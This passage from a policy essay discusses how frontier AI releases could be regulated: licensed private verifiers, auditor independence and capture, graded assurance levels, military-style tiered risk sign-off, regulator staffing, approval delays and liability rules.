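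Supporters argue that private verifiers could develop methods that the government lacks. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article about an earlier draft of FRONTIER, says the draft would license private verifiers instead of paying CAISI to run the tests because the tests don't exist yet. The verifiers would monitor risk continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If one found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The verifier couldn't block the product itself, so a release could go ahead if the attorney general or the court disagreed.

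Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that competition will keep verifiers good, because developers will avoid those that are slow, incompetent or expensive. But a lenient verifier can also be fast and cheap, and in Gujarat, factories that chose their own auditors paid them less than an honest audit costs. The article also relies on the threat that the Commerce Department would revoke a verifier's licence for biased or shoddy work. That threat is more convincing than competition, provided someone in government can recognise shoddy work, and the article supports keeping a strong measurement team there.

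The small number of clients makes independence harder. If five companies were divided among three verifiers, at least one verifier would have at most one client, and would lose all its business in this field if that client left. A public body could avoid this dependence by assigning verifiers to developers and paying the verifiers from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment. It could also repeat some of their tests.

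The July bill left much of this to later rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the rules an Under Secretary of Commerce would have to write, including those on conflicts of interest, funding, minimum requirements for assessments and loss of a licence. The bill created that official's post in a single line of its definitions. An office that didn't yet exist would therefore decide whether a verifier could work for a developer it hoped would hire it again.

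Industry critics object to handing over so much information. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about an "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements. A leak of a model's weights or training methods could do great harm. Verifiers could reduce that danger by working on the developer's premises and computers, as METR's staff did at Anthropic. The developer should not control what the verifiers tell the regulator, even if it can ask them to keep trade secrets out of the public report.

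*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest comes from an audit of particular systems over a limited time. The highest would require continuous checks that hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, and the methods for that aren't fully developed. The paper suggests that frontier developers start at the lowest level and that the most advanced of them aim for the second in the near term.

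Assurance levels describe how far people can trust an audit, not how much risk is acceptable. A company could earn the highest level for an accurate report that its model is very dangerous. But a regulator could link assurance to risk by requiring a higher level as a model becomes more capable. A developer might need only a short audit for a model well below a capability threshold, but continuous checks for one above it.

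### Signatures that rise with the risk

In the US military, larger risks must be accepted by more senior officials. Its safety standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (Department of Defense, 2012), rates a risk as high, serious, medium or low based on the severity and probability of the harm. Under the department's acquisition rules, a programme manager can accept medium and low risks, a programme executive officer accepts serious ones, and only the head of acquisition for the service can accept high ones. A representative of the system's users must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

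Suppose a fault in a new aircraft could kill its crew, which the standard classes as catastrophic. Under the standard's suggested probability bands, the risk is high if the chance of this happening over the aircraft's life is at least 1 in 1,000, serious if it is lower but at least 1 in a million, and medium below that. The manufacturer supplies much of the analysis, but the government accepts the risk.

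An AI version of the standard could let a product manager accept small risks but require approval from the chief executive for larger ones, the board for still larger ones, and a public regulator for any that could kill thousands of people. This would reserve outside reviewers' time for the most dangerous decisions. The scale would need changing, however, because the standard puts one death in the same top category as a million.

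Having more senior people sign off on greater risks may also do less good in an AI company than in the military. A senior defence official oversees many programmes, so has less stake in the success of any one than its manager does. In an AI company, the chief executive may care more about the next model than anyone else does. Escalating decisions to more senior people is therefore a poor substitute for independence unless the highest risks go to someone outside the company.

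In the aircraft example, calling the probability 1 in 1,100 instead of 1 in 900 would avoid the most senior signature. The military standard partly addresses this problem for software, whose chance of failure it describes as very hard to estimate. It rates software by how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has, then prescribes how thoroughly the team must analyse and test it. If the team leaves out the work required for the most critical software, it must record a high risk.

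An AI regulator could adopt the same rule. A developer that skipped a required test of a model with access to critical systems would need outside approval, however small it thought the chance of disaster. Missing evidence would count against the developer, which couldn't substitute a convenient estimate. The rule wouldn't help if the developer ran every test but interpreted the results too favorably, so an outsider would still need to check some of the lower grades.

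### Expertise and capture

Few people can judge whether a frontier model's safeguards are adequate, and developers pay many of those who can. METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic took about 0.6 person-years. At that rate, four studies a year at each of five companies would take about 12 people, or about 48 to cover four thresholds instead of one. A government could afford to pay 48 people, but finding that many with the right skills and no financial tie to a developer would be much harder.

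A regulator that lacks its own experts tends to rely on the applicant's. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification work on the 737 MAX airliner. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's safety assessment of its new flight control software assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unintended activation. Pilots could not do so in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The government's approval of the aircraft had rested partly on Boeing's judgement of its own safeguard.

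Government evaluators who work inside AI companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would learn more than evaluators who only visit. They might also come to share the company's assumptions or hope for a job there. The law could rotate them between companies, much as Gujarat limited auditors to three consecutive years at one factory. It could also make them wait before joining a developer. A long waiting period would discourage some good applicants, so the government would have to pay more to attract them.

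### Delay and blame

Requiring approval would also delay models that turn out to be safe. In the earlier example of a $10 billion disaster, suppose a month's wait costs the developer and its customers $20 million. The review is worth that cost if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points, say from 3% to below 2.8%. For a model that could do only $100 million of harm, the review would have to lower the chance by more than 20 points. A sensible system would therefore require prior approval only where the possible harm is very large.

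OpenAI waited 12 days between the limited preview of GPT-5.6 and the reported approval of a broad launch. This shows that a government can decide quickly, but nobody outside knows what officials checked, so it doesn't show that they can review a model well in that time. A legal deadline would help developers plan, but the law would also have to say what happens if the regulator misses it. An understaffed regulator would let models through unreviewed if a missed deadline counted as approval, and could hold up releases for months if it counted as refusal.

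Officials who approve a dangerous model can expect public blame, but few people notice the benefits lost when they hold back a safe one. This could make officials too cautious. Publishing the reasons for each refusal, along with an estimate of the benefits lost to the delay, would make excessive caution easier to see. Political pressure can also push officials toward approval, especially if they fear that a foreign rival will get ahead.

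Sign-off may also shift responsibility away from the developer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient was injured when a balloon catheter burst during heart treatment. The US Supreme Court held that federal law barred state-law claims that the catheter's design was unsafe, because the FDA had given it premarket approval. A manufacturer with such approval therefore faces less pressure from lawsuits to exceed the regulator's requirements, even though it may be the first to learn of a fault.

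If the same rule applied to AI, approval would reduce the damages a developer has to pay for harm, so the developer would have less reason to report risks honestly. Congress could avoid this by stating that approval is no defence to a claim for damages. The SAFE AI Act draft combines government power to block a model with liability for the model's unintended actions against third parties. Liability would matter most for harms the company could afford to pay for, while the power to block a model would matter most when the harm exceeded what the company could pay.
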